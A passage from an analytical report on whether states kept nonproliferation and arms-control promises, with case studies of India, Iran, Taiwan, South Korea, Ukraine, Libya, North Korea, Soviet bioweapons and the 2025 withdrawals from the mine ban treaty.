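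The 1974 explosion is best described as a breach of India's promises, though their loose drafting made it easy to defend. The promises did not mention explosives, whereas the NPT, which India had refused to sign, bans "other nuclear explosive devices". A supplier also cannot narrow an old contract just by announcing how it interprets the wording. But the suppliers were right about the physics, and India's later conduct supports them. Kerr (2011) observes in *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* that the 1998 weapons tests leave little doubt that India put the experience of 1974 to military use.

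### Why the warnings did not stop the test

In 1971, Henry Kissinger's secret trip to China suggested that India could not count on American help against Beijing. The same year, India signed a friendship treaty with Moscow, and when it went to war with Pakistan, the Nixon administration sided with Pakistan. These events gave India more reason to want a bomb and less to fear from displeasing Washington.

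In 1972 American officials worked out what they could do if India broke its promise. The papers attached to Joseph Sisco's *SRG Meeting on Indian Nuclear Developments* (1972), a State Department briefing, identify only one nuclear penalty likely to matter, which was withholding enriched uranium from Tarapur, an American-built power station near Bombay. That could eventually deprive India of up to 400 megawatts of electricity. But France or the Soviet Union might supply the fuel instead, and India could refuse to pay the $15 million it owed for fuel and the $73 million it owed on the reactor loan. The punishment (S in the compliance rule) was modest, and part of it would have fallen on the supplier.

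The officials were also divided about how harsh to be. A mild reaction might encourage other countries that were close to building a bomb, but a severe one would cost Washington its remaining influence over India. They leaned towards publicly stating their displeasure and ending any cooperation that might directly help India build a weapon.

American officials also failed to foresee India's test. The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011) cites the historian George Perkovich's conjecture that India began building the components in spring 1972 and that Gandhi approved the final preparations that September. That same month, American officials told their British counterparts that the odds that India would decide to test were about even. A Japanese diplomat had already said that India had decided to test, and in which desert, but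 the Americans discounted his view because it was not official. In 1973, an American scientist posted to India grew suspicious when Indian officials kept him away from key people and laboratories.

The official inquiry afterwards found "no sense of urgency" among the intelligence agencies, which reported less on India in the 20 months before the test than they had earlier. It attributed this partly to the low priority policymakers had given the subject. Lack of interest was therefore a bigger problem than lack of clues.

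India carried out the nuclear explosion at 8 a.m. on 18 May 1974. Two hours later, its foreign secretary told David Schneider, the senior American diplomat in New Delhi, that the purpose was to keep up with technology for mining and earth-moving. Schneider replied that the news would cause considerable shock in Washington, according to his *Telegram 6591 From the Embassy in India to the Department of State* (1974). In *Indian Nuclear Explosion* (1974), he reviewed Indian leaders' public statements, including Gandhi's remark the year before that India was studying nuclear explosions, and concluded, "We find no dissimulation here."

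### Canada cut off supply and the United States hesitated

Canada suspended nuclear cooperation at once and asked India to accept stricter safeguards. India declined, and Canada ended all nuclear cooperation with it, a Canadian minister later told parliament (openparliament.ca). The full break came in May 1976. The Soviet Union then provided what Canada had withdrawn, so the cut-off hurt India less than Canada intended.

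Kissinger, by then Secretary of State, wanted a low-key response to the test (Krishnaswami 2007, *What US thought of India's 1974 nuke test*). In June he admitted to the Canadian foreign minister that American safeguards had been "lousy" too, according to the Wilson Center's summary of their meeting in *Memorandum of Conversation* (1974). That August, an official at the US Atomic Energy Commission argued in *Staff Paper on NSSM 156* (1974) that Washington had warned India against this use of CIRUS and had a "compelling political need" to raise the matter. But he advised waiting until India had given assurances about Tarapur, where the United States still had interests at stake.

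Sarkar (2019) writes in *Not Much beyond "Carterpuri"* that by the summer of 1976 the Ford administration could no longer deny that American material might have gone into the device India tested in 1974. The United States had known from the start that it had supplied India with heavy water, so the two-year delay was a political choice. It is a clear example of a supplier declining to find a breach because that would oblige it to act.

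### The quarrel over fuel for Tarapur

The Tarapur agreement of 1963 was much stricter than the promises about CIRUS. The United States would supply all the station's enriched uranium for 30 years, India would use no other fuel there, and inspectors would check it. The IAEA took over the inspections in 1971 by mutual agreement.

The 1978 law put the two governments at odds. After a grace period, it barred nuclear exports to any state, other than the recognised nuclear powers, that did not open all its nuclear facilities to inspection. India refused to do so, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American nuclear exports, would not approve two shipments due in 1979 and 1980. President Carter overruled the commission. The House voted to block the sale, but the Senate let it go ahead by 48 votes to 46 after Carter telephoned half a dozen senators, according to ThePrint.

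In Parliament of India's *Reported Decision of U.S. Government to Terminate Nuclear Fuel Supply Agreement* (1981), a member read out a newspaper account of the Carter administration's argument for continuing the fuel supply. Deputy Secretary of State Warren Christopher had warned that if the fuel stopped, India would probably consider itself free of its obligations and might then extract plutonium from the American fuel it already had. He added that the upheaval in Iran and the Soviet intervention in Afghanistan made good relations with India vital. A crisis had made Washington more lenient, as one would expect from the compliance rule.

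The leniency did not last. In April 1981 India's foreign minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao, told parliament that only the first shipment had arrived. He argued that a 1978 American law could not apply retroactively to a 1963 agreement that had the force of a treaty. American negotiators had replied that the law bound them, and had suggested ending the agreement amicably.

Rao had the stronger legal argument. India had not broken the Tarapur agreement, and the United States stopped meeting its obligations because of what India had done at another reactor and refused to do elsewhere. Schelling noted that a legislature can make a government's threats more believable by taking away its discretion, but here the loss of discretion left the government unable to keep its promise. This report classifies the Tarapur promise as ended by the supplier.

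The station stayed open after the cut-off. France supplied the fuel under the terms of the American agreement until 1995, when it adopted the full-inspection requirement itself. China then supplied the fuel, followed by Russia from 2001 to 2004. India claimed that once the agreement expired in 1993, it could use the plutonium in Tarapur's spent fuel for any purpose, including weapons. Wisconsin Project's *Tarapur* (1984), which argues the American side, said that this claim already breached the agreement. The later Emirati agreement avoids this problem by keeping its main conditions in force for as long as the supplied items remain in use.

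### Trade restored on new terms

India tested weapons again in 1998, but by 2001 the Bush administration was considering a strategic partnership with it. Indian officials made nuclear trade the central issue. In July 2005 President Bush promised Prime Minister Manmohan Singh that he would seek changes to American law and international export rules.

In return, India committed to separate its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones, place the civilian ones under IAEA safeguards, sign an Additional Protocol for them, continue its moratorium on nuclear tests and refrain from spreading enrichment and reprocessing technology. It kept its weapons programme, and its military facilities stayed closed to inspectors.

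Congress allowed the President to waive the full-inspection requirement and the export ban that followed the 1998 tests. It approved the agreement itself by 298 votes to 117 in the House and 86 to 13 in the Senate, and it took effect in December 2008. That September, the other members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group had agreed to exempt India from some of their guidelines, which let each government decide whether to trade with India. France soon signed an agreement, and Canada, whose reactor had made the plutonium for the 1974 device, signed one in 2010.

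Like the 1956 text, the new agreement can be read differently by each side, because it is vague about what happens if India tests again. Either side may end it on a year's notice, but the two must first consider whether a "changed security environment" prompted the act at issue. India could cite this clause to defend a test. The United States also promised to support an Indian fuel reserve and to help find other suppliers if deliveries stopped. Indian politicians said the reserve would keep the reactors running after a test, while the State Department said the American promises would not protect India from the consequences of testing. American law still requires a cut-off if India tests, unless the President waives it.

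The Bush administration argued that denying India nuclear trade for three decades had not worked and that India had a relatively good record of not spreading the technology. India also made a real concession by accepting inspectors at its civilian sites. But it obtained trade without meeting the condition Congress had adopted in response to India's test, so the deal was mainly a waiver, with some renegotiation. India's growing value to Washington did more to end the long denial of trade than any change in India's nuclear policy.

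### Iran before and after 1979

Under the Shah, Iran sought nuclear technology from several Western countries. The United States supplied Tehran with a research reactor in 1967, fuelled with highly enriched uranium, and in 1974 the Shah set a goal of about 23,000 megawatts of nuclear power. The West German company Kraftwerk Union began two large reactors at Bushehr on the Persian Gulf, and the French company Framatome won a $2 billion contract for two more. Iran Watch's *A History of Iran's Nuclear Program* says Iran also reportedly invested $1 billion in an enrichment plant in France owned by Eurodif, a European consortium.

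As a member of the NPT, Iran had promised not to build nuclear weapons. Akbar Etemad, who ran its nuclear programme, later recalled the Shah's view that Iran did not need a bomb for the time being because it was the strongest power in its region, but that if this changed over the next 20 years, "We would have to see what needs to be done." Iran was keeping its promise, but on a condition that its suppliers had not agreed to. Etemad told *Le Figaro* in 2003 that he had set up a research team so that the country's leaders would have the technology to decide in time (Wesolowsky, 2015).

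The 1979 revolution replaced Iran's government and ended its alliance with Washington, and both Iran and its foreign suppliers abandoned their commitments. The new government cancelled the French reactors in April and stopped paying for Bushehr, where Iran had already spent some $3 billion. Kraftwerk Union ended its work there on 31 July, with one reactor largely complete and the other about half built. The United States stopped supplying fuel for the research reactor. Iran never received any enriched uranium from its share in Eurodif, and Iranian officials have since cited this as a reason for Iran to enrich its own.

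No outside party had shown that Iran was misusing what it had received. Supply ended because the political relationship did. We label these contracts "ended" and attribute that to both sides.

At first the revolution made a weapon less likely. According to NTI, Ayatollah Khomeini froze construction at Bushehr and did not restart the nuclear programme until 1982, two years after Iraq invaded. This fits the expectation that changes in threat matter more than changes of leader, since the same government that froze the programme revived it during the war. Iraqi aircraft repeatedly bombed Bushehr between 1984 and 1988.

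Iran also found new partners. PBS's *Timeline of Iran's Nuclear Activities* (2010) records that China helped open a research centre at Isfahan in 1984 and supplied it with a training reactor the next year, and that Argentina agreed in 1987 to provide a new core for the Tehran reactor. Alongside these public projects, Iran worked secretly on centrifuges, which it later told the IAEA had begun in 1985. The equipment and designs came from a clandestine network based in Pakistan. The outside world learned of the enrichment plant at Natanz only in August 2002, when an Iranian exile group revealed it.

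The prospect of nuclear trade gave the United States more influence over India than cutting off supplies had. The IAEA's governing board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement in September 2005 and reported it to the UN Security Council in February 2006. India voted for both resolutions despite strong objections at home. Shortly before the second vote, the American ambassador had said publicly that Congress would reject the nuclear deal with India if India did not support Washington on Iran.

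### Taiwan's two attempts

Taiwan's interest in a bomb followed China's first nuclear test in 1964. The United States is first known to have been aware of the project in June 1966, according to Thinking Taiwan's *Taiwan's Nuclear History*. In 1967 Taiwan's defence ministry proposed acquiring the means to produce plutonium. Wu Ta-you, a physicist who advised President Chiang Kai-shek, opposed the plan and was instrumental in stopping it, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed*. But Taiwan later acquired a Canadian research reactor much like CIRUS.

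Taiwan wanted the option of building a nuclear bomb within a few months, with the material, engineers and plant already in place. The Diplomat's *Taiwan's 20th Century Brush With a Nuclear Capability* (2019) describes this as presumably too short a time for either Beijing or Washington to intervene. A promise not to build a bomb would have allowed these preparations, so the United States sought a promise about reprocessing, which Taiwan gave in 1976.

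Taiwan's promises did not satisfy the United States, which secretly confronted Taiwanese leaders in 1976, 1977 and 1978 to make sure that suspicious research had stopped. The National Security Archive's *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* concludes that Taiwan resisted hard and left Washington uncertain, even though it was a dependent ally. To rely less on promises, the United States then sought to move the reactor's used fuel, which contained plutonium, to American territory, and it monitored Taiwanese scientists by working with them on permitted projects.

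Taiwan's security worsened during these years. The United States recognised Beijing in 1979 and ended its defence treaty with Taiwan a year later. In the late 1980s Taiwan again moved to build a secret plant for separating plutonium, which would have broken its commitments to Washington.

This time the CIA had a source inside, Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, deputy director of the main nuclear institute. He had been informing it for six years when the United States secretly flew him out in January 1988. President Chiang Ching-kuo died that month. Under American pressure, Taiwan stopped building the plant, shut down the research reactor and gave up its heavy water, while denying any plan to make weapons. Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) reported the closure that March.

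Chang's departure forced both governments to act. American officials expected Taiwan to identify and prosecute him, which would have embarrassed both sides. Earlier pressure had relied on Taiwan's cooperation and stopped particular activities. The 1988 settlement removed the equipment, and Taiwan is not known to have tried again.

### South Korea and the French plant

South Korean President Park Chung Hee sought nuclear weapons because he feared losing American protection. Han (2020), in *South Korea and Nuclear Weapons*, traces the programme to the Nixon administration's plan to withdraw American troops while North Korea remained a threat. The Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb* draws on a CIA report that dates Park's authorisation to late 1974, though it judges that he wanted the bomb mostly for political and symbolic reasons. An American intelligence report that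 reached Kissinger said Park wanted bombs by 1977.

South Korea planned to get the plutonium from a reprocessing plant it was buying from France. IAEA safeguards would have covered the plant, so the purchase broke no rule. According to a State Department memorandum released by the National Security Archive, the United States objected because South Korea would have weapons-grade plutonium on hand if it ever abandoned safeguards.

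The CIA officer Richard Lawless found signs of the secret programme in early 1975, months after Park had authorised it. South Korea joined the NPT that April, partly because India's test had led the United States and Canada to press reluctant states to ratify. The country thus pledged not to acquire nuclear weapons while it was running a programme to develop them. In June Park told American journalists that South Korea would have to develop nuclear weapons if it lost the American nuclear umbrella.

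The United States kept pressing South Korea to give up the French plant. Ambassador Richard Sneider told Seoul that the plant would endanger its whole partnership with the United States, including on security. American officials saw "an element of bluff" in South Korea's refusal to give way. Canada, which was selling South Korea a power reactor, also applied pressure, and France cooperated, according to History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions*. South Korea ended its talks with France in January 1976, and Park suspended the weapons programme that December.

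Some of the work continued after that. The government of President Chun Doo Hwan, who took power after Park's assassination, closed the nuclear weapons and missile institutes in 1982. In this case a change of government strengthened a promise, perhaps because Chun, a general who had seized power, needed American approval more than Park had.

South Korea never misused the French plant because France never delivered it. But its weapons programme conflicted with the NPT from the day South Korea ratified the treaty, and it is fair to call this a breach that American pressure reversed.

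### Why pressure worked on two of the four

Security dependence is the most obvious difference. South Korea and Taiwan faced larger or more heavily armed neighbours and relied on the United States to deter them. India had no such protector to lose, and neither did Iran after 1979.

Dependence on an ally can also lead a state to seek a bomb. Park and the Taiwanese leaders wanted one because they doubted American protection, so a threat to withdraw that protection could have confirmed their fears. If a state expects to lose its protector anyway, the threatened penalty S shrinks. The threat worked on South Korea because American troops were still there and the alliance was clearly worth keeping. It worked less well on Taiwan, which gave way in the 1970s but tried again after the defence treaty had ended. Suppliers who use an alliance as leverage therefore need to make it look reliable, which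 is Schelling's point that a threat needs a matching assurance.

Early detection gave Washington time to act but did not guarantee that it would. In South Korea, the Americans learned of the programme within months, before France had delivered anything. In Taiwan, a well-placed informant revealed the second plant before it was finished. Iran, by contrast, had been working on centrifuges for 17 years by the time outsiders knew about Natanz, and had trained people who could rebuild what it lost. In India's case, early detection was not enough. Canada noticed the suspicious fuel six years before the test, and India openly said what it thought it was allowed to do, but the suppliers had no response that India feared.

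The suppliers' priorities changed between the cases. Before India's test in May 1974, the Nixon White House cared little about proliferation and much more about China and the Soviet Union. The same Secretary of State dealt with South Korea after the test, but by then the danger of ignoring another programme was clear and Congress was watching. South Korea faced more pressure partly because India had succeeded. In 1980 and again in 2005, Washington wanted India as a partner and relaxed its conditions.

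A fourth difference, which gets less attention but may matter as much, is whether other suppliers would fill the gap. The United States, Canada and France acted together against the South Korean plant. When Canada cut off India, the Soviet Union stepped in. France, China and Russia in turn kept India's Tarapur plant running. China and Argentina helped Iran after the Americans and Germans had left. A supplier that imposes a penalty alone may do little more than send the recipient to another supplier.

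The four cases cannot show which of these factors mattered most, because the two states that gave way were dependent, closely watched and short of alternative suppliers all at once. India's case suggests that detection achieves little without a penalty, and Taiwan's suggests that a penalty has to remove the means of breaking a promise as well as extract a new one.

| Case | Political shock | Outcome | Time to detection |
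|---|---|---|---|
| India: CIRUS reactor and heavy water | Shift in alliances and war, 1971 | Breached by the recipient, though India disputes this; Canada then ended supply | Warning signs six years before the test; India announced the test itself within hours |
| India: fuel for Tarapur | No new shock; US law of 1978 after India's test | Ended by the supplier | Not applicable |
| India: full-inspection condition | Shift in alliances as Washington sought a partnership, 2001–2008 | Waived by the supplier, with some new terms | Not applicable |
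| Iran: reactor and fuel contracts | Change of government and shift in alliances, 1979 | Ended by both sides | Not applicable |
| Iran: safeguards | War with Iraq, 1980–1988 | Breached by the recipient | About 17 years |
| Taiwan: 1970s research | Chinese bomb; American opening to Beijing | Renegotiated under pressure after a suspected breach | About two years after China's first test |
| Taiwan: 1980s reprocessing plant | Shift in alliances, 1979–1980 | Breached by the recipient, then reversed | Before the plant was finished |
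| South Korea: weapons programme | American troop withdrawals | Breached by the recipient, then reversed | A few months |

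## Pledges to give up a weapon, and which ones lasted

Buyers of nuclear technology made promises about how they would use it. Some states have made a larger promise, to do without a weapon altogether. Several of them have since faced a new government, the loss of an ally or a war. South Africa, Argentina and Brazil asked outsiders for little in return. Ukraine, Libya, North Korea and Iran gave something up in exchange for promises from stronger states, so either side could break the bargain.

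### South Africa disarmed before the government changed

South Africa's apartheid government secretly built six nuclear weapons and began a seventh. President F. W. de Klerk's government took them apart in 1990 and 1991, according to South African History Online's *The Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons*. South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991 and agreed to inspections that September. De Klerk did not tell parliament about the weapons until 24 March 1993. In a statement that the United Nations published, South Africa stressed that it had destroyed every device before joining the NPT, which did not oblige it to disclose them.

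Thirteen months after that speech, elections ended white rule and made Nelson Mandela president, but the pledge held. The IAEA confirmed the dismantlement in August 1994, and South Africa joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group the next year. Mandela's successor, Thabo Mbeki, remained committed to the NPT, as the Carnegie Endowment (2004) noted.

The change of government tested South Africa's pledge less than it might seem. Mandela's party had long opposed the bomb, so the new leaders did not want one. The threat that had prompted the programme had also faded, because Cuban troops were leaving Angola and the Cold War was ending. De Klerk also left his successors no weapons, and some historians suspect that this was one of his aims. A new government that wanted a bomb would have had to build one with inspectors in the country.

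*The Agency's Verification Activities in South Africa*, from the IAEA, describes a mandate to verify that South Africa had declared everything. This was hard because nobody had inspected the enrichment plant while it was making bomb material, so inspectors had to work backwards from old production records.

South Africa gave up its weapons but kept the uranium from them. In 2015 the Center for Public Integrity, an American investigative newsroom, reported that about 485 pounds (220 kilograms) remained at a research centre near Pretoria, enough for half a dozen bombs. South Africa had refused repeated American requests to give it up. The uranium is under IAEA inspection, so keeping it breaks no promise, but it would let South Africa reverse its pledge more quickly.

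### Argentina and Brazil inspect each other

Argentina and Brazil never had nuclear weapons. In the 1970s and early 1980s, both had military governments and worked on uranium enrichment in plants closed to foreign inspectors. Neither had joined the NPT, which they considered unfair to states without nuclear weapons.

Relations between Argentina and Brazil began to improve while both countries were still under military rule. They settled a dispute over hydroelectric dams in 1979 and signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980. Civilians took office in Argentina in 1983 and in Brazil in 1985, and the new presidents, Raúl Alfonsín and José Sarney, invited each other into the secret plants. In 1990 their successors renounced nuclear explosives. A year later the two governments created a joint agency, ABACC, through which each country's inspectors check the nuclear material at the other's plants.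 The IAEA also inspects both countries. Argentina joined the NPT only in 1995, and Brazil only in 1998.

The arrangement has survived Argentina's economic collapse in 2001 and many changes of ruling party in both countries, probably largely because each government both makes the promise and relies on the other's. A breach would revive an arms race with a neighbour that sends in its own inspectors and has strong reasons to react. In the compliance rule, the chance of detection (p) and the chance of a response (q) are both high, and neither depends on the attention of a distant supplier.

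Argentina and Brazil renounced nuclear weapons, but both can still enrich uranium and both have refused the Additional Protocol. In 2004 Brazil screened its centrifuges from IAEA inspectors, saying that it was protecting a commercial design. It's hard to say how much civilian rule contributed to the renunciation. Relations between the two countries thawed in 1979 and 1980, under military rule, which suggests that the threat fell first and elected governments then built on that.

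### Ukraine kept its promise and Russia broke one

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, Ukraine had the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal on its territory. Its parliament had already declared in July 1990 that it wanted the country to be free of nuclear weapons. Mariana Budjeryn gives two reasons for this in *When Ukraine Traded Nuclear Weapons for Security Assurances* (Arms Control Today, 2022). The Chernobyl disaster had turned Ukrainians against all things nuclear, and the weapons' chain of command ran to Moscow, which made the weapons an obstacle to independence.

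Ukraine still wanted compensation. In January 1994 the United States agreed to pay for destroying the missiles, silos and bombers, and Russia agreed to send reactor fuel equivalent to the uranium in the warheads. Ukraine joined the NPT that November. On 5 December the United States, Britain and Russia signed the Budapest Memorandum, formally the *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine's accession* (1994). They committed to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force or economic coercion against it. They promised to seek help from the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto, only if Ukraine faced aggression or threats involving nuclear weapons, and to consult about anything else.

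Ukrainian negotiators knew the Budapest Memorandum gave them less than they had asked for. The United States offered "assurances" and refused to use the word "guarantees", which would have implied a readiness to fight, according to *Budapest Memorandum Myths*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University. Budjeryn says that the three powers mostly repeated promises they had already made to other states, and that only the duty to consult was new.

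Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine in 2014. The other signatories of the Budapest Memorandum met in Paris on 5 March without the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, who was in the city. The American and British ministers issued a statement supporting Ukraine. Russia invaded the rest of the country in 2022.

Ukraine has kept its side of the agreement, and could hardly have broken it once the last warheads had left for Russia by 1996. Russia plainly broke its promise. Whether the United States and Britain broke theirs is less clear, and CISAC argues that they did not, because they had never promised troops. American officials did tell the Ukrainians in 1993 and 1994 that Washington would act if Russia broke its word, and the United States later gave Ukraine well over $100 billion in aid. But nobody had specified what "act" meant, so Ukraine had no agreed standard for judging the 2014 response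 inadequate. Schelling's criticism of the Marshall Plan's vague threats applies equally to vague assurances.

### Libya gave up its programme and its ruler fell

Libya had belonged to the NPT since 1975, but it broke its promise under the treaty by secretly buying centrifuges and a bomb design from the Pakistani network that also supplied Iran. In December 2003, after months of secret talks with Britain and the United States, its ruler Muammar Gaddafi announced that he would give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. Within months the United States had removed the centrifuge parts and the bomb design. It lifted most sanctions in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006.

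Gaddafi came to think that Libya had received too little for giving up its weapons programs. In late 2009 he delayed the removal of the country's last five kilograms of highly enriched uranium for about a month. He had also hidden some of his chemical weapons. In 2011 an uprising became a civil war, NATO aircraft intervened with the Security Council's authority to protect civilians, and rebels killed Gaddafi that October. This violent change of government led to fuller compliance, as the new authorities declared the hidden chemical shells to international inspectors and had destroyed them by early 2014.

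The United States and Britain had given Gaddafi no written promise to leave him in power. President Bush had said only that Libya's good faith would be returned. The intervention therefore broke no specific commitment, but Gaddafi had reason to think that better relations would include his survival, and that is what other governments remember.

### North Korea and the failures on each side

The 1994 Agreed Framework between North Korea and the United States was an exchange in stages. North Korea would freeze its plutonium reactor and reprocessing plant at Yongbyon, stop building two larger reactors and remain in the NPT. The United States would arrange the supply of two modern power reactors by a target date of 2003, send 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year in the meantime and move towards normal relations.

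The United States was slow to carry out the deal from the start. Republicans hostile to it won Congress within weeks of the signing, oil deliveries often came late, and the main US trade sanctions were not eased until 2000. Builders poured the first concrete for the reactors in August 2002, when the first reactor should have been nearly finished. These delays didn't formally violate the agreement, because the 2003 completion date was only a target, but they gave North Korea little reason to expect the rest of what it had been promised.

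By the late 1990s North Korea was cheating on the Agreed Framework by buying enrichment technology from Pakistan. The agreement covered plutonium facilities explicitly, but enrichment only by reference to a 1992 declaration in which the two Koreas had renounced both. American officials confronted North Korea in October 2002 and said it had admitted to an enrichment programme, which North Korea denied. The United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments that December. North Korea expelled the inspectors, restarted the reactor and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the NPT. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea argued that it had already served all but one day in 1993, before suspending an earlier withdrawal. It tested a bomb in October 2006.

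Both sides had changed their thinking about the deal. George W. Bush took office in 2001 with advisers who distrusted it, and after the attacks of 11 September he named North Korea part of an "axis of evil". But North Korea's enrichment purchases began under Clinton, so the change of government in Washington cannot explain the breach, though it helps to explain why the United States responded by letting the whole agreement collapse.

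That response led to the loss of a freeze that had worked for eight years. Inspectors had watched the frozen plant throughout, and two unfinished reactors, which could have produced plutonium for dozens of bombs a year, had fallen into ruin. North Korea kept the freeze on visible buildings while secretly breaking its wider promise, which supports the idea that bans on visible facilities last better. The Bush administration could have contested the enrichment without stopping the oil at once, though its defenders say it couldn't go on supplying a partner that was cheating. North Korea's first bombs used plutonium, the material the freeze was meant to block.

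### The Iran deal, from American withdrawal to war

In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent, keep no more than 300 kilograms of it, and apply the Additional Protocol. In return, the other powers lifted nuclear sanctions. President Obama did not submit the deal to the Senate as a treaty, so his successor could leave it on his own authority. Trump did so on 8 May 2018 and reimposed sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly found Iran within the limits.

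Iran stayed within them for another year while European governments tried to make up for the lost trade. It then exceeded them openly and step by step:

- In July 2019 it passed the limits on its stockpile and on the level of enrichment.
- In January 2021 it began enriching to 20 percent, and a month later it stopped applying the Additional Protocol.
- In April 2021 it began enriching to 60 percent.

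Iran argued that the deal allowed it to reduce its compliance if others reimposed sanctions, and the European parties disputed this.

These steps fit the compliance rule, because Iran had suffered sanctions even while complying, so the threat of them could no longer deter it. Fear of something worse, such as an attack or the return of UN sanctions, still restrained Iran, as perhaps did the hope that a later American president would rejoin the deal. President Biden negotiated but did not rejoin it. By 2024, American officials estimated that Iran could produce enough uranium for a bomb in a week or two, compared with about a year under the deal.

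In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Iran responded in July with a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA, according to Xinhua's *Iran's atomic chief says nuclear talks not authorized by supreme leader* (2026). In September Britain, France and Germany used a provision of the 2015 deal to bring back UN sanctions. On 28 February 2026 Israel and the United States attacked again, striking Tehran and other cities. A ceasefire began on 8 April, and on 18 June Iran and the United States signed a memorandum to end the war, with 60 days to settle the nuclear question.

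The draft terms repeated old promises and added some new ones. The Jerusalem Post, citing an Iranian official who had spoken to Reuters, reported that Iran would neither produce nor acquire nuclear weapons, would dilute its highly enriched uranium inside the country and would not enrich until the two sides reached a final deal. The United States would temporarily waive oil sanctions and would release $25 billion of frozen assets. The 17 August deadline passed without a final agreement.

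In early December 2026 no agreed limit on Iranian enrichment was in force. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that Iran did not trust the United States but would talk if it saw sincerity, according to Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026). Iran's security chief has ruled out sending the enriched uranium abroad (RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*). Press TV's *Iran mission rejects arbitrary caps on ‘inalienable’ right to enrichment* (2026) reported that Iran's mission in Vienna denies that any binding agreement caps enrichment at 3 percent. Iran's remaining commitment is its NPT pledge not to build a bomb, with hardly any inspection to support it.

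### The Soviet germ-weapons programme

The Soviet Union broke its pledge on biological weapons without any political shock. In 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans making or stockpiling germ weapons. It was also one of the three governments that held the treaty's official documents. Within about two years it had set up Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug maker. Biopreparat eventually employed tens of thousands of people and worked on turning anthrax, plague and smallpox into weapons.

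The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth but could not prove it. They learned more in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the Soviet biological weapons programme's institutes, defected to Britain. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed and ordered it closed. Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to visit one another's sites, but the visits broke down within a few years, mainly over access to Russian military laboratories, and the United States still says that Russia has an offensive programme.

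With p close to zero, the size of the penalty made no difference. Some Soviet officials believed that the United States was cheating too, and without inspections they had no way to find out otherwise. The change of government revealed the Soviet breach but did not prove that it had ended.

### Five countries leave the mine ban

The most recent test of such a pledge involves a much cruder weapon, the anti-personnel mine, which its victim sets off. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, also called the Ottawa Convention, forbids its members to use, make, store or transfer these mines. According to Human Rights Watch (2025), 166 countries had joined as of December 2025. Five of them, all neighbours of Russia, gave notice in summer 2025 that they would withdraw.

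| State | Joined | Notice given | Left | Years as a member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | 2003 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | 22 |
| Estonia | 2004 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | 21 |
| Latvia | 2005 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | 20 |
| Finland | 2012 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 | 14 |
| Poland | 2012 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 | 13 |

All five blamed the danger from Russia. Lithuania also argued in its notice, the United Nations' *Lithuania* (2025), that membership did not protect a country from mines on its own soil, because Russia had never joined the treaty and had laid mines all over Ukraine, which was a member. Poland complained in its notice, the United Nations' *Poland* (2025), that an enemy could exploit the "military asymmetry created by our legal and moral restraint". Finland said in its much shorter notice, the United Nations' *Finland* (2025),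 that it wanted the weapon back in case of a long, large-scale war.

Changes of government do not explain much of these withdrawals, because large cross-party majorities in all five parliaments approved them. *Från umbärlig till nödvändig?*, from the Swedish defence research agency (FOI), gives most weight in Finland's case to new assessments of Russian tactics, based on the war in Ukraine. It also cites political shifts in Finland and the United States, and Finland's demographic and economic conditions.

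Only five of the treaty's 166 members, or 3 percent, have left, but all five are among the eight that share a land border with Russia. Of the other three, Ukraine has tried to suspend its membership, and only Norway and Russia's ally Belarus remain as before. The low overall rate makes the treaty look sturdier than it is, because most members' commitment has not been tested. Norway's decision to stay shows that a Russian border did not make leaving inevitable, though Norway's terrain gives it better protection.

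The exit clause may have led the others to leave sooner. A withdrawal takes effect after six months, but if the state is then at war, it has to wait until the fighting ends. The drafters meant to stop members from dropping the ban when they most wanted to. Ukraine, which is at war, announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, and the other members declared that the treaty doesn't allow this, as Abramson (2026) reports in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*. The clause protects the ban during a war but weakens it beforehand, because a government that fears an invasion has to leave while it is still at peace.

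The treaty did have an effect while it lasted. Finland did not join until 2012 because it relied on mines to defend its border, but it then destroyed a stockpile of about a million. *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms* (Newdick, 2026) reports that Finland is now moving to restart production on about the same scale. Rebuilding the stockpile will take time and money that Finland would not have had to spend if it had never joined.

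### Leaving in the open and cheating in secret

Finland and the Soviet Union each ended up with a weapon they had renounced, but only the Soviet Union cheated. Finland used an exit clause that every member had accepted, gave its reasons in public and stayed bound for the six months of notice. Other states had time to argue with it, adjust their defences or try to change its mind. They had no such chance with the Soviet Union, which broke its pledge in secret, and its example still makes it harder to trust any pledge on germ weapons that can't be checked by inspection. A state that leaves lawfully also keeps its credibility on other commitments, which is why few people think Finland's promises are now worthless.

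Although the exit clause made the five withdrawals lawful, we count them as promises that did not last and label them "ended". Anyone who had planned on Finland having no mines, such as a neighbour or a demining charity, must now plan for it to have them. A supplier has the same problem when it sells equipment that lasts 40 years, relying on a promise that the buyer may cancel at six months' notice.

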